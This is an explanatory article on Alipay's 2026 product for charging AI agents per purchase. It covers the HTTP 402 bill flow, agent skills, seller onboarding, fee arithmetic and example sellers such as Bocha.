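# Alipay's payment product for sales to AI agents

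## What did Alipay launch in April 2026?

On 28 April 2026, Alipay, one of the two companies that dominate mobile payment in China, launched its receiving product (支付宝AI收), a payment service for sellers whose customers buy through AI agents. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools and services. Businesses, one-person companies and individual developers in mainland China can use the product to charge each time an agent buys something from them, such as a web search or a market report.

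The product has no proper name in English. In its launch release, Alipay called it an "AI payment processing product", which could describe many payment products. The Chinese name is more specific. It ends in 收 (to receive or collect), while the Chinese name of Alipay's older consumer product, Alipay AI Pay (支付宝AI付), ends in 付 (to pay). Alipay AI Pay lets a user pay through an agent, and the newer product lets the seller collect the money.

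Alipay offers the receiving product on its website for AI payments, to businesses of any size in the Chinese mainland. Small sellers can use it instead of building their own payment and settlement systems. The seller registers a service, and Alipay collects the money for each purchase. The release named one early customer, the search service Bocha. On the same day, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *支付宝正式发布“支付宝AI收”，个人开发者0费率使用* (2026) that merchants who already take payment through Alipay can connect their services to agents without setting up new collection tools, and that individual developers pay no fee until the end of the year.

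The April release offered nothing to sellers outside the mainland. That had begun to change by September, when 李 (2026) reported in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* that Alipay and Ant International, an affiliate that handles payments abroad, were offering people who build AI products a joint package with payment services in more than 200 countries and regions.

Payment companies call this business acquiring, which means accepting payments for a merchant and settling the money to the merchant's account. Alipay has long done this for shops and websites, and says it reaches more than one billion consumers and 80 million merchants in China. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, founded Alipay in Hangzhou in 2004. Alipay now belongs to Ant Group, and Alibaba owns a third of Ant, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026). The ownership is relevant here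 because several of the agents that can pay through Alipay come from Alibaba or Ant.

### Agents, skills and one-person companies

The launch release singled out "OpenClaw-type agents". OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. Users run it themselves, give it instructions through messaging apps and extend it with add-ons. In China people call such agents "lobsters". Unlike with a shop's own chatbot, the user decides what the agent can do and where it may buy. Alipay applies the "OpenClaw-type" label broadly, including to Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic.

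The add-ons, called skills, are installable sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent to use a service. For example, Alipay wrote a skill to introduce its own agent payments. It is a short document in Chinese that opens with a list of questions that should trigger it, such as "what is Alipay AI payment?". The agent then sends a web request to Alipay's server. If the server returns the product description, the agent shows it to the user. If the server returns HTTP 402, the web status code for "Payment Required", the agent passes that response to a second skill, which handles the payment. The document also includes instructions for server errors and for users who decline to pay, in which case the agent should respect the choice and explain that the content costs money. Apart from the web request, the document contains hardly any code. A person who can write clear instructions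 and run a small server has most of the skills needed to sell something to agents.

This is why Alipay is interested in one-person companies, or OPCs, which appear in the headline of the release. The term literally means a business run by one person, but in China it has come to imply that AI does much of the work. Zhou and Fan, in *China Bets on AI ‘One-Person Companies’ to Boost Employment*, distinguish OPCs from ordinary freelancing by the founder's use of AI tools to manage the whole business, from product development to customer service. The Jiading district government's *AI-powered one-person companies take off in Jiading* (2026) adds finance and project management to the tools' jobs, and notes that Shanghai's five-year plan for 2026–30 recognises the model. Liang, Wang and Li (2026), in *AI Enables One-person Startup Boom*, connect the model's rise at the start of 2026 directly with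 agents such as OpenClaw.

Local governments are supporting AI-enabled one-person companies. The support includes cheap offices, access to computing power and a 1-billion-yuan fund in Hangzhou (Caixin Global, 2026). Guangdong followed on 16 March with the first provincial plan, which covers three years. Its goals for 2028 are 100 hubs and 1,000 "leading" companies (Macao News, *Guangdong is supporting AI-enabled one-person companies with a new action plan*).

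It is harder to tell how many such companies exist. China registered nearly 7.32 million new one-person companies in 2025, 42.3% more than the year before. But much of that growth came from a change in company law, which now allows one person to own several one-person companies. The number is a poor guide to how many founders run their business with AI, and an even worse guide to how many have a service that an agent would buy.

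### Why a checkout page suits a person better

量子位 illustrated the receiving product with an example purchase. A user asks an AI agent, called a "lobster", for the latest analysis of the AI industry. The agent requests a report from the seller's server and learns that it costs 0.02 yuan. The user authorises the payment and the agent gets the report.

In an ordinary online checkout, the seller's site would handle the same sale by showing a page with the item, the total and a QR code. The buyer would open the Alipay app on a phone, scan the code, read the amount, confirm with a password or a fingerprint, and go back to the site to collect the goods. An agent works by sending a request to a server and reading the reply, and a picture of a QR code is of little use to it as a reply, so it has to stop and ask its user to pay. Agents in China were in roughly this position until the autumn of 2025.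 They could help with an order but then had to send the user to a separate payment page, as Finextra's *Alipay's agentic AI tech goes live with coffee ordering app Luckin* recounts.

Half a minute at a checkout is tolerable for a cup of coffee, but it is far too long for a search result that costs two fen, especially when an agent working on a research question may want dozens of them. The seller's server must also match each payment to one of many incoming requests. Sellers of online data have usually handled this with accounts. The customer registers, pays in advance and receives a secret key to send with every request. This works well for a company that will make thousands of requests, but it is a lot of trouble for someone whose agent needs one result from a seller it has never dealt with.

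Agents would be better served if the server included a machine-readable price in its reply and let them pay and repeat the request without leaving their task. HTTP 402 exists for such replies, and Alipay used it as the basis of its product for receiving payments.

As the trade publication The Paypers points out, existing payment infrastructure was not designed for non-human counterparties. At launch, though, Alipay's product still involved a person. In the release's example, the agent tells the user the fee for a Bocha search and returns the result only after the user confirms the payment. The product therefore removed the checkout page but kept the decision people make there. Confirming the payment for a single report is easy, but confirming fifty searches at two fen each would bring back much of the nuisance. Alipay has since made three additions to the receiving product, which 李 reported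 in September. Machine Pay charges automatically for each use by an agent, and the article compares it to a water or electricity meter that nobody has to watch. Vibe Pay charges each time someone uses a web page or small app that its maker built with AI, and Skill Pay is for selling a skill once or by monthly subscription.

### From September 2025 to April 2026

Alipay approached this from the buyer's side. In April 2025 it released a connector that lets developers build Alipay payments into agents, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. The first consumer service built on it came on 11 September 2025, when Alipay (2025) announced that customers of the coffee chain Luckin could order and pay by talking to the AI assistant in Luckin's app. A customer chose a drink, said "place order" and paid after an identity check, all within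 the conversation. The announcement did not use the name Alipay AI Pay, but *智能体商业6-12个月将迎爆发？* (陈, 2026) dates that product to the same month. By February 2026 Alipay counted 100 million users of AI Pay.

In the Luckin case, the agent belonged to the seller. Luckin already had its prices, menu and Alipay account in one place, and the assistant sold only Luckin's coffee. An agent that belongs to the user, however, may contact any seller's server. Alipay had been thinking about such agents for some time. At a meeting of the web standards body W3C in Hangzhou on 20–22 April 2026, Alipay engineers contrasted the mobile era, in which users choose which app to open, with an AI era in which the user decides to "authorize my agent to act on my behalf". The slides, Alipay's *Exploration and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026), deal mostly with phones, cars and glasses. China Daily's *AI agents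 set to revolutionize payment biz* (2026) later described the same shift, from users interacting directly to users authorising agents to act for them.

At the same meeting on 21 April, Alipay (2026) opened AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents. A user installs AI Pay in the agent, tells the agent to enable Alipay payments and verifies their identity. To make a purchase, the user then states a need, such as renewing a membership, confirms the order and authorises the payment. Alibaba Cloud's agent JVS Claw and Ant's own DTClaw already had AI Pay installed, and users of other agents could add it themselves.

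Users' agents could now pay, but a small seller still had no simple way to charge an agent for a single request. Alipay launched the receiving product a week later, on 28 April, to fill that gap.

Alipay's release of 21 April lists several tools it had already given developers, including AI Tipping, for collecting tips inside an agent, and AI subscription payment, for charging by number of uses or length of time. The Paypers therefore somewhat overstated the gap when it wrote that small businesses had typically needed to develop their own payment and settlement infrastructure to earn money from agents before the launch. According to 量子位, the receiving product added a separate price request and settlement for every call from an agent. The seller needs no prior relationship with the user and no subscription to manage.

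Each purchase uses both products. In the two-fen and Bocha examples, the seller collects through the receiving product and the user pays through the AI Pay skill. A seller can therefore take payment only from agents whose users have Alipay and have installed AI Pay, or are willing to install it on the spot. Alipay also describes the products separately. When it introduced two more services in May, AI Wallet and Token Pay, it said they extended its AI payment infrastructure, following AI Pay for consumers and a processing product for businesses and developers, according to Electronic Payments International.

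### Who has reported on it

There is plenty of English coverage of the launch, but nearly all of it repeats Alipay's press release. FF News and Financial IT both reprinted the release word for word as *Alipay Launches AI Payment Processing Product to Help Businesses and OPCs Thrive* (2026), except that Financial IT left out the sentence on where to find the product. TechNode Global's *Alipay introduces AI payment service for autonomous agents* paraphrased it, and The Paypers did the same with some commentary. bne IntelliNews' *China's Alipay launches AI Pay for autonomous agents* (2026) similarly repeated the earlier announcement of 21 April. The four articles on the launch all rest on one press release from Alipay, which sells the product, so they count as one source.

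量子位's article includes details missing from the English release, such as the Chinese name and the price in the example. But its byline reads "friends of QbitAI", which suggests that the text came from outside the newsroom, quite possibly from Alipay. Later independent reporting is less enthusiastic. 陈, writing for the financial news outlet Yicai in August, judged that commerce through agents was still at an early stage and far from large-scale business. Cheng, in *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era*, addressed the motive, writing that China's payment platforms no longer want to be only the last step of a transaction and are competing to be the place where a service begins. Neither article explains how a payment works. The best source for that is Alipay's developer documentation, because developers' software will fail if the instructions are wrong.

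## How does a payment from an agent to a seller work?

Alipay has publicly released a set of skills for the agent's side of a purchase. Alipay's *Payment Skills*, the introduction to the set on the code-hosting site GitHub, lists five: one describes the product, one connects a user's wallet, two handle payments, and one reports problems to Alipay. The skill for payments that begin with an HTTP 402 response is the most useful for understanding the receiving product. Version 1.0.7 of this skill was on ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, by 20 April 2026, eight days before the launch. That date comes from the security scan in ClawHub's *alipay-pay-for-402-service* (2026).

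These skills cover the buyer's side. They also show a good deal about the seller's side, because the agent has to handle whatever the seller's server sends. However, what happens inside that server must partly be inferred.

### HTTP 402 and the A2M protocol

HTTP 402 went largely unused for decades. The code includes no price or payment method, so anyone who wants to charge with it has to add both.

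*Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes two payment systems that use HTTP 402. L402, one of the earliest, takes payment over the Bitcoin Lightning network. The newer x402, from the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets the seller choose which digital currency to accept. Most other work on HTTP 402 has also relied on cryptocurrency, and in the month of Alipay's launch, *APEX* (2026) still described adapting it to ordinary money as under-explored. Alipay's system does use ordinary money. The user pays in yuan from an Alipay account, and neither side needs a cryptocurrency wallet.

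These payments follow Alipay's A2M protocol, a set of messages between agents and merchants. The protocol is called A2M in the skill for Alipay's demonstration merchant and A402 in other Alipay documents. It is unrelated to *A402* (2026), a research design for cryptocurrency payments.

A complete purchase of the industry report in 量子位's example, at 0.02 yuan, would go as follows.

| Step | From and to | Contents | Signature |
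|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent to seller | Request for the report | None needed |
| 2 | Seller to agent | Status 402 and the bill | Seller's |
| 3 | Agent to Alipay | The same bill, unchanged | Seller's, which Alipay checks |
| 4 | Alipay to user, through the agent | Product, price, seller's name, transaction number, payment link | Alipay's, in the link |
| 5 | User to Alipay | Payment in the Alipay app | None documented; Alipay checks the user's identity |
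| 6 | Agent to Alipay | Transaction number, to check the payment | None documented |
| 7 | Agent to seller | The original request, with the payment proof | Probably Alipay's |
| 8 | Seller to agent | The report | None documented |
| 9 | Agent to Alipay | Fulfilment receipt | None documented |

### The request and the bill

In 量子位's example, the user has already installed a skill from the seller. The skill gives the agent the report's address, and the agent sends an ordinary web request.

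This request gives the seller's server very little information. 量子位's report is an illustration, but Alipay runs a real demonstration server for its introductory skill, where it is both the seller and the payment company. According to Alipay's instructions, the agent's request to this server needs no account, key or other credentials. The agent must use a setting that displays the full reply, including technical lines that a program would normally hide, because one of them contains the bill.

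The bill is in a header that Alipay calls "Payment-Needed". A header is a labelled line of information that comes before the content in a web message. The bill is written in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols so that it passes safely through systems built for text. Anyone can decode the bill, because base64 is not encryption.

Alipay's payment skill does not list the fields in the bill, but some can be inferred. The payment command takes only the file with the bill as input, and Alipay returns the product's name, the price and the seller's name. The bill must therefore either contain these details or refer to records that Alipay already holds. It must also carry the seller's signature, since the skill includes an error message for when that signature fails Alipay's check.

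This kind of digital signature uses a pair of keys. The seller keeps the private key and registers the public key with Alipay, probably when creating the "application" that 量子位 lists among the steps for joining. The seller's server uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of the bill. Alipay can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, but not to produce a new signature. The check fails if someone changes the price from 0.02 yuan to 0.01 or puts in another payee, or if a single character goes missing by accident. The agent doesn't have the private key, so it cannot repair a bill it has damaged.

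Alipay instructs the agent to save the header to a file exactly as it arrived, without decoding it, because a language model produces text piece by piece and can drop or "correct" something in the middle of a long meaningless string. A conventional program copies long strings reliably and would not need this instruction. Much of the skill deals with such mistakes by language models. Alipay warns that they may shorten web links, print the same output twice, try to open the picture of a QR code or stop to ask for confirmation at the wrong moment. The skill's flow chart also contains an error: it sends an agent with a working wallet directly to payment, skipping the step in which the agent saves the bill. The detailed instructions further down give the correct order.

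An agent that follows these instructions does not have the price when it receives the bill. In 量子位's account, however, the agent tells the user that the report costs 0.02 yuan before the user has installed the AI Pay skill. Both accounts can be right if the seller also gives the price in readable form, for example in the body of the 402 reply or in the seller's own skill. One small seller appears to do this. Glama's *alipay-mcp-server*, an entry in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes an independent developer who sells five AI skills through Alipay for 0.10 to 0.50 yuan per use. The agent gets a free preview and the price first, then the full text after payment. Nothing in Alipay's skill ensures that the readable price matches the signed one, so a careful user would go by the amount that Alipay shows.

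### Paying in the Alipay app

The agent communicates with Alipay through a command-line tool called alipay-bot, which it operates by typing commands. Before it acts on the bill, the agent uses the tool to check whether the user has connected an Alipay wallet. If not, another skill guides the user through connecting one. If the wallet service returns an error, the purchase ends.

Once the agent has a working wallet, it gives alipay-bot the name of the file that holds the bill. Alipay checks the seller's signature and creates an order with a 32-digit transaction number. It sends back a short text with the product, the amount, the seller's name, the transaction number and two links. The link opens the Alipay app on a phone, while on a computer it opens an Alipay page with a QR code for the user to scan. Some agents can also show the QR code in the conversation.

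Payment therefore still involves a QR code and, for people at a computer, a checkout page. The agent finds the seller, fetches the bill and later collects the report. It must copy Alipay's text into the conversation verbatim and ask the user to say when they have paid. Alipay states in bold, near the beginning and end of the skill, that the agent must wait at this point and not run through the remaining steps by itself.

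At this stage, only Alipay can connect the user's account with the seller, the product and the amount. The agent has seen the details of the order, but the user pays inside the app, so the agent never handles a password or fingerprint. The seller's server has issued a bill, but it is not clear from the buyer's side whether Alipay also notifies the server when an order is open or paid.

The payment link works for about five minutes. Alipay explains the links more fully in its other payment skill, which handles ordinary Alipay checkout links that a merchant or user has put into the conversation. Alipay says each link contains signed details and works for only one payment and only with that user's account. As with the bill, changing one character makes the link invalid.

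Alipay doesn't explain the five-minute limit, but its instructions suggest that it wants to keep the link private. The agent must not store the link in logs or send it through a channel the user has not chosen. People often talk to agents through messaging apps, where old messages stay visible for years, and an expired link is of little use to anyone who finds it there. A short limit also makes it less likely that the user pays after the agent has moved on to something else or the seller has withdrawn the offer. The bill can expire too, although the skill doesn't specify when. The agent then requests the report again and receives a new bill. It must complete the whole payment process for each new bill and may not reuse the record of an earlier payment.

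These steps suit an occasional purchase. Machine Pay charges automatically, so it has to replace the link and the wait with some kind of permission that the user gives in advance.

### The proof, the report and the receipt

After paying, the user tells the agent, which then verifies the payment by running another alipay-bot command with the transaction number and the address of the report. The tool checks with Alipay whether the payment went through. If it did, the tool repeats the original request to the seller with a payment proof.

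The repeated request has to match the first one. For a report at a fixed address, the address is enough. A search service may also need the user's search terms, which the command accepts along with extra headers. The agent then gets a single answer containing the transaction number and the seller's reply. Alipay's example of this answer doesn't include the proof, so the language model probably never handles it. This is a sensible design because it keeps the model from garbling or leaking the proof.

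*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a payment by an agent into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. It describes how, in x402, the agent's second request contains a signed payment, which the seller or an intermediary still has to verify and settle. The A2M protocol combines authorisation and payment in the Alipay app, so the user has already paid by the time the agent returns to the seller, and the agent brings only evidence of the payment.

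The seller's server must check that this proof of payment is genuine, because any agent could claim to have paid. Most likely Alipay signs the proof, and the server either checks the signature with Alipay's public key or asks Alipay about the transaction. Signing and checking signatures are standard parts of connecting a business to Alipay. The security company Snyk examined Alipay's general skill for sellers in *alipay-payment-integration* (2026) and found instructions for both.

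A buyer may be able to use a genuine proof of payment more than once. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) analyses this problem in x402. If a server releases the content before recording the payment as used, several requests sent close together with the same credential can all get the content. The server can prevent this by checking and recording the payment in one indivisible operation before it releases anything. The same reasoning applies to any system in which a buyer shows a server evidence of payment, so it probably applies to the A2M protocol. Alipay forbids agents to use old payments to fake new ones, but this rule is an instruction in a text file that a dishonest buyer can delete, so the seller's server or Alipay's has to prevent reuse.

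If the server records the payment first, marking the proof as used, and then crashes before sending the report, the buyer has paid but can't use the proof again to get the report. A well-built server would therefore store what each transaction number paid for and let the same buyer request it again. The buyer's skill does not show whether Alipay's software for sellers does this.

The skill is also inconsistent about who contacts the seller for the second request. Alipay states in the privacy section that alipay-bot communicates only with Alipay's servers, but a table in the same section lists the seller's server as the destination of the payment proof, and the tool returns the seller's reply. Either the tool contacts the seller directly, or Alipay's servers fetch the report on the agent's behalf. The difference hardly matters for a report with a fixed address, but if the user is buying a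 web search, the second arrangement would let Alipay see the search terms and results along with the payment.

When the report arrives, the agent has to pass it on without changing or simplifying any of it. Alipay says users will complain otherwise. This rule suits a person who has bought a document to read, but it works less well for an agent that buys thirty search results to write one answer.

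Finally, the agent sends Alipay a fulfilment receipt, retrying up to three times if Alipay's system is busy. The command contains only the transaction number, with no copy or description of what arrived. The receipt therefore shows that the agent reported a delivery, but not whether the user got the right report or a good one. The skill does not specify what Alipay does with the receipt. Alipay might keep it as a record in case of a dispute or use it to decide when to pay the seller.

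### When a purchase fails

If the signature on the bill fails Alipay's check, Alipay does not create an order and no money moves. The agent may try again twice, using a ready-made command that requests the report again, extracts the new bill from the reply, removes any line breaks and sends the result to alipay-bot. The language model does not have to copy anything itself, which suggests that Alipay considers careless copying a likely cause of the failure. If the bill still fails after both retries, the agent tells the user that the merchant's signature did not pass and stops. At that point, the seller is more likely to be at fault. Alipay's error message lists the usual causes, which are problems with the signed content or the type of signature, or a public key that does not match the seller's application.

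A valid signature shows only that a registered seller issued the bill and that nobody has changed it since. A seller can also sign a valid bill for a worthless service.

The user can also decline to pay. Alipay treats this as normal behaviour that doesn't need to be reported as a problem. The agent has no payment proof, so the seller's server would answer any further request with another 402. If the link has expired, the agent can start over by requesting the report again.

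Another problem can arise when the user neither pays at once nor refuses. Under the skill for 402 payments, the agent continues only if the user's next message indicates that payment is complete, and any other message ends the process. Suppose the user asks an unrelated question and then pays two minutes later, while the link is still valid. Alipay has the money, but the agent has closed the purchase. The transaction number is still in the conversation, so a capable agent could probably resume the purchase, but the skill has no instructions for doing so. In its skill for ordinary checkout links, Alipay handles this better by telling the agent to ignore unrelated messages and keep waiting.

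If the buyer has paid but the seller's reply has no content, the agent must stop immediately and give the user a description of the fault and the transaction number. It stops before the step where it would send the fulfilment receipt, so Alipay should have a paid order without a receipt, which could help to identify the problem. But the 402 skill has no command for requesting a refund. An empty delivery is also not one of the situations in which the agent offers to report a problem to Alipay, although the user can ask it to. The agent must then show the user the text of the report and wait for approval before sending it.

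This check catches only an empty reply. A report that breaks off halfway, last year's edition, or an apology from the seller for a technical fault would all count as content. The agent may well notice the problem, but the next step in its instructions is still to hand over what it received and confirm delivery to Alipay.

Sellers can also make mistakes that prevent a purchase from starting. The independent developer's shop on Glama provides sample settings that connect the agent to the shop at an unencrypted address. Alipay's skill requires the agent to refuse any unencrypted address for paid content as a possible attack. The shop's customers may never run into this check because the shop has its own software for collecting purchases, but an agent using Alipay's skill with that address should refuse to continue.

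A user can pay and get nothing, because the user pays before the seller delivers. x402 works the same way. *A402* proposes a solution for cryptocurrency payments, which uses secure hardware and special signatures to make a payment final only if the seller has carried out the request correctly and delivered the result. Alipay stands between buyer and seller, so it could hold back the money instead. In September it announced an "AI wallet agent" that will follow a purchase from the user's request to the result. According to 李, the agent will make the final payment only after the transaction is complete and the result confirmed. The example was a cup of coffee, and 李 does not say whether this will also apply to a two-fen report.

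## What must a seller do, and what can it earn?

To charge agents through Alipay, a seller needs a contract, a registered application and a server that can issue bills and check payment proofs. According to 量子位, the seller signs up and signs the contract, creates an application, and then installs a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, on its own server.

### Joining

The contract makes the seller an Alipay merchant. The application is Alipay's record of the program that will collect the money, including an identification number and the seller's public key. With the SDK, the seller should not have to write the code for signatures and proofs from scratch. Glama's entry for the independent developer's shop also offers other sellers a free integration guide, with sample code in five programming languages.

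An agent can do much of the work of signing a seller up, using a skill that Alipay wrote. Two security services scanned the skill on 27 May 2026. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *alipay-merchant-onboarding* (2026), the seller describes the business in ordinary words, the agent recommends an industry category, and a command-line tool submits the applications. According to Snyk's *alipay-merchant-onboarding* (2026), the tool can look up the seller's existing contracts, apply for new ones, upload files and release the application. The agent also searches Alipay's service marketplace and registers the seller's service there if no suitable listing exists.

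Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe, while Snyk rated it a medium risk, partly because it gives an agent direct access to a merchant's payment account. A seller who uses it should at least check the recommended category, since payment companies often set fees and document requirements by industry. Few sellers seem to have taken this route. The directory page skills.sh's *alipay/ai* shows 23 installs of the onboarding skill, although that count excludes anyone who got it elsewhere or filled in the forms on Alipay's website.

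Glama's entry mentions a guide to Alipay's "required documents" but does not say what they are. For its ordinary payment products, Alipay normally asks a company for its business licence and its legal representative's identity details. An individual normally needs a personal Alipay account with a verified name. The receiving product probably has the same requirements. A one-person company would then count as a company, because it has a business licence even if the founder is the only person working there.

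Merchants that already collect money through Alipay only have to connect a skill for their service to users' agents. 量子位 doesn't explain how this works, but judging by Alipay's skill for ordinary checkout links, the merchant's existing system probably produces a link, which the agent passes to the user. If so, the merchant would have to write the skill but wouldn't have to change its payment system. This suits a shop selling coffee or memberships better than a service selling thousands of search results.

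Every other seller has to run a server that meets the basic requirements Alipay lists in the introduction to its general integration skill. The seller must use encrypted connections, sign its messages, and check Alipay's signature on every payment notification before acting on it. It should keep complete transaction logs and test in a sandbox, a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. The seller's domain name also needs an ICP filing, a registration that Chinese authorities require for websites hosted on the mainland and that may well take a hobbyist longer than the programming.

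That list covers Alipay's payment products in general, and Alipay may not enforce all of it for sales to agents. For example, the unencrypted address in the independent developer's sample settings also lacks a domain name. Either the settings are out of date or a seller can start trading without meeting every requirement.

### Fees and rewards

Individual developers pay no fee until 31 December 2026. Alipay set that date at the launch, and 凤凰网科技's *支付宝升级AI支付开发者激励计划，最高提供5660元Token补贴* (2026) still gave it three months later, at the end of July. Neither that article nor the one on the launch gives the rate that will apply afterwards or the rate that companies pay now. Alipay's release of 26 May promised individual developers "zero payment processing fees" and also gave no later rate.

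The fee waiver might not cover one-person companies, even though Alipay named them in the headline of its launch release. The waiver is for individual developers. If Alipay applies that term strictly, a founder who has registered a company pays a fee that an unregistered competitor does not.

Between 29 July and 21 August, Alipay also offered developers credit for AI models on Alibaba Cloud if they signed up, connected one of three collection services and got enough different users to pay them. Developers earned 10 yuan for reaching ten paying users, another 50 yuan at 100 users, 100 more at 1,000, 500 more at 5,000 and 5,000 more at 50,000. The maximum was 5,660 yuan, but as 凤凰网科技 pointed out, 5,000 of that was for reaching the last level. A developer with 5,000 paying customers, which would be a success for a one-person business, got 660 yuan.

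### The arithmetic of small payments

Ten thousand sales at 0.10 yuan each bring in 1,000 yuan before fees. With payments this small, how Alipay calculates the fee affects what the seller keeps more than the percentage does. The table shows what would remain under three assumed fees. The 0.6% rate is in line with what Chinese merchants commonly pay for mobile payments, but it is not a published rate for the receiving product.

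| Price per sale (yuan) | Income from 10,000 sales | After a 0.6% fee | After a fee of 0.01 yuan per sale | After a fee of 0.10 yuan per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 198.80 | 100 | −800 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 994 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 4,970 | 4,900 | 4,000 |

A 0.6% fee on a sale of 0.02 yuan is only 0.00012 yuan, or about one eightieth of a fen, the smallest unit of Chinese money. Alipay cannot deduct that from a single payment, so it has to round the fee or add up many sales first. If it added up 10,000 of these sales, it would take 1.20 yuan. If it rounded each fee to the nearest fen, it would take nothing on any sale up to about 0.83 yuan. If it rounded each fee up to a whole fen, it would take half of the seller's income from two-fen sales. A seller of two-fen reports should therefore check the contract's rounding rule before its rate.

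A fixed fee per transaction would be much worse. At 0.10 yuan per sale, the seller of a 0.10-yuan skill would earn nothing, and the seller of a 0.02-yuan report would lose 0.08 yuan on every sale. American card processors often add a fixed charge of around 30 US cents to their percentage fee, about a hundred times the price of that report. This is one reason websites have usually sold subscriptions and prepaid credit instead of charging for each request.

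Sellers can avoid this problem by selling uses in bundles. *Alipay Components*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AgentScope, describes ready-made software for doing this. The software checks whether the user has a subscription, returns a purchase link if not, and deducts one use for each call. If a network fault makes the program send the same deduction twice, the system can count it once. A user who buys 100 uses at 0.10 yuan each makes one payment of 10 yuan, so even a fixed fee of 0.10 yuan would take only 1%. However, the user has to pay the 10 yuan upfront to a seller whose work they may never have seen.

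Waiving the 0.6% fee saves a developer only 6 yuan on 10,000 sales at 0.10 yuan each, and costs Alipay the same amount. The temporary rewards were worth more to a beginner. Ten customers who each bought one 0.10-yuan skill would have earned the developer 1 yuan in sales and 10 yuan in cloud credit.

Neither is enough to live on. To take in 5,000 yuan a month, a modest wage in a large Chinese city, a developer would need 50,000 sales at 0.10 yuan each, or more than 1,600 a day. At 0.50 yuan, it would take 10,000 sales a month. This income also has to cover the server and any language model the seller uses to produce the answer.

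### Bocha and an independent developer

Bocha, the customer that Alipay named at the launch, provides web search to AI applications including DeepSeek. It sells searches to agents through a paid skill called "bocha-web-search-a2m", available on Alipay's agent platform, Tbox, and on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent. The release mentions in the same sentence that Bocha handles more than 30 million calls a day, which could be misread as the number of searches that agents buy. The Paypers' *Alipay launches AI payment processing product for agentic commerce* also gives the two facts together.

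The 30 million daily calls are Bocha's entire traffic, and paid agent purchases can be only a small part of it. Users pay for such searches through Alipay AI Pay, which had processed 300 million transactions in its whole history by 26 May, according to Alipay. Bocha would have handled about 840 million calls in just the four weeks between the launch and that date.

Most of the traffic presumably comes from large customers that have accounts and secret keys. Selling to agents is an additional outlet for a search engine that Bocha already runs, so it can wait for customers. Even a small share would be worth having. As an illustration, if one call in a hundred came from an agent paying two fen, Bocha would take in 6,000 yuan a day. Alipay has not published Bocha's price or its sales through the skill.

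The independent developer on Glama, who trades as 相光域, is closer to the people Alipay describes in its publicity. Three of the shop's five skills cost 0.10 yuan per use: an analysis of how personality types get along, a weekly selection of AI tools, and a tool that turns one sentence into a specification for a game's sound effects. The other two, for fact-checking and "deep analysis", cost 0.50 yuan each. Using all five once would cost a customer 1.30 yuan.

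The shop shows that a single developer can put small paid services on sale to agents, but Glama gives no sales figures, so it's unclear whether anyone buys them. The developer also gives away guides to joining Alipay and connecting its payment products. These may attract other developers, who are probably easier to reach than people looking for a personality analysis.

### What the seller still has to do

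The receiving product collects payments but does little to bring in customers. An agent usually learns of a seller because the user has installed the seller's skill or connected its server. Sellers can also register with a marketplace during onboarding, which may help because agents can search it. Their listings still have to compete with others there, and a new skill has no reputation.

Alipay opened a larger sales channel, its AI open platform, on 7 July 2026. A merchant packages its service as a skill, an agent or a connector, and can then offer it through Alipay's assistant Abao (阿宝) and on phones, cars, smart glasses and other companies' AI applications. 李俊, the president of Alipay's business group, presented the platform as a hub for creating agents, distributing them and handling payment. However, it opened as an invitation-only trial intended for companies and service providers, not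 for individuals selling a 0.10-yuan skill. The first to join included KFC, Luckin, the bubble tea chain Mixue and the taxi service Didi, which were already well known.

*AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (李, 2026) describes a wider chicken-and-egg problem. Users have little reason to set up agent payments while there is little to buy, and merchants have little reason to offer anything while few users can pay. Bocha can tolerate this because it has other customers, but a developer whose only product is a paid skill cannot.

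Sellers also have to set their own prices, and the lowest possible price is one fen (0.01 yuan). A seller who charges 0.02 yuan can cut the price only by half, and anything worth less than a fen has to be sold in a bundle. Confirming a two-fen search takes the user as much effort as confirming a two-yuan report, so a seller may do better selling one finished report than the hundred searches behind it. The independent developer tries to make that effort worthwhile by offering a free preview, such as a sample result for two personality types, before the agent asks for money.

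How easily a buyer can copy the goods depends on where the seller keeps them. Alipay's demonstration shop keeps its content on the server until someone pays, so copying the public skill doesn't give anyone the content for free. Copying doesn't help with a search service such as Bocha either, because each customer needs a new answer to a new question.

The independent developer is more exposed to copying. According to Glama, payment unlocks the full text of the skill file, which contains the instructions. The buyer's agent can then carry them out, which saves the developer the cost of running a language model. But although the developer charges "per call", a buyer can pay 0.10 yuan once, save the file, reuse it and publish it for others. The weekly selection of AI tools is safer because each week's copy soon loses its value.

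Handling a refund request can cost more than the sale brought in. If a developer spends two minutes checking a complaint about a 0.10-yuan skill, at 30 yuan an hour that costs 1 yuan, as much as ten sales bring in. Refunding every complaint automatically would be cheaper, but a dishonest buyer could then keep the text and get the money back. A seller could limit the loss by allowing each user only a few automatic refunds and checking larger claims by hand. Alipay's public instructions for 402 payments leave this to the seller, though the law may still require a refund in some cases.

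### Token Pay and the additions of September 2026

Alipay introduced Token Pay on 26 May for companies that make AI models. These companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word, or sell monthly memberships that include a certain amount of use. Alipay describes Token Pay as a single service for subscriptions from customers worldwide and token top-ups inside an agent. Two Chinese model companies, MiniMax and Stepfun, said at the launch event that they would use Alipay's AI payment products for top-ups, memberships and marketing campaigns.

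Top-ups are an obvious product to sell through an agent. An agent uses tokens whenever it works, and if it runs out halfway through a task, its user has an immediate reason to buy more. Top-ups and memberships also usually cost far more than a few fen, so fee rounding hardly matters. A small developer is more likely to be a customer of a company that sells top-ups or memberships than to collect money through Token Pay.

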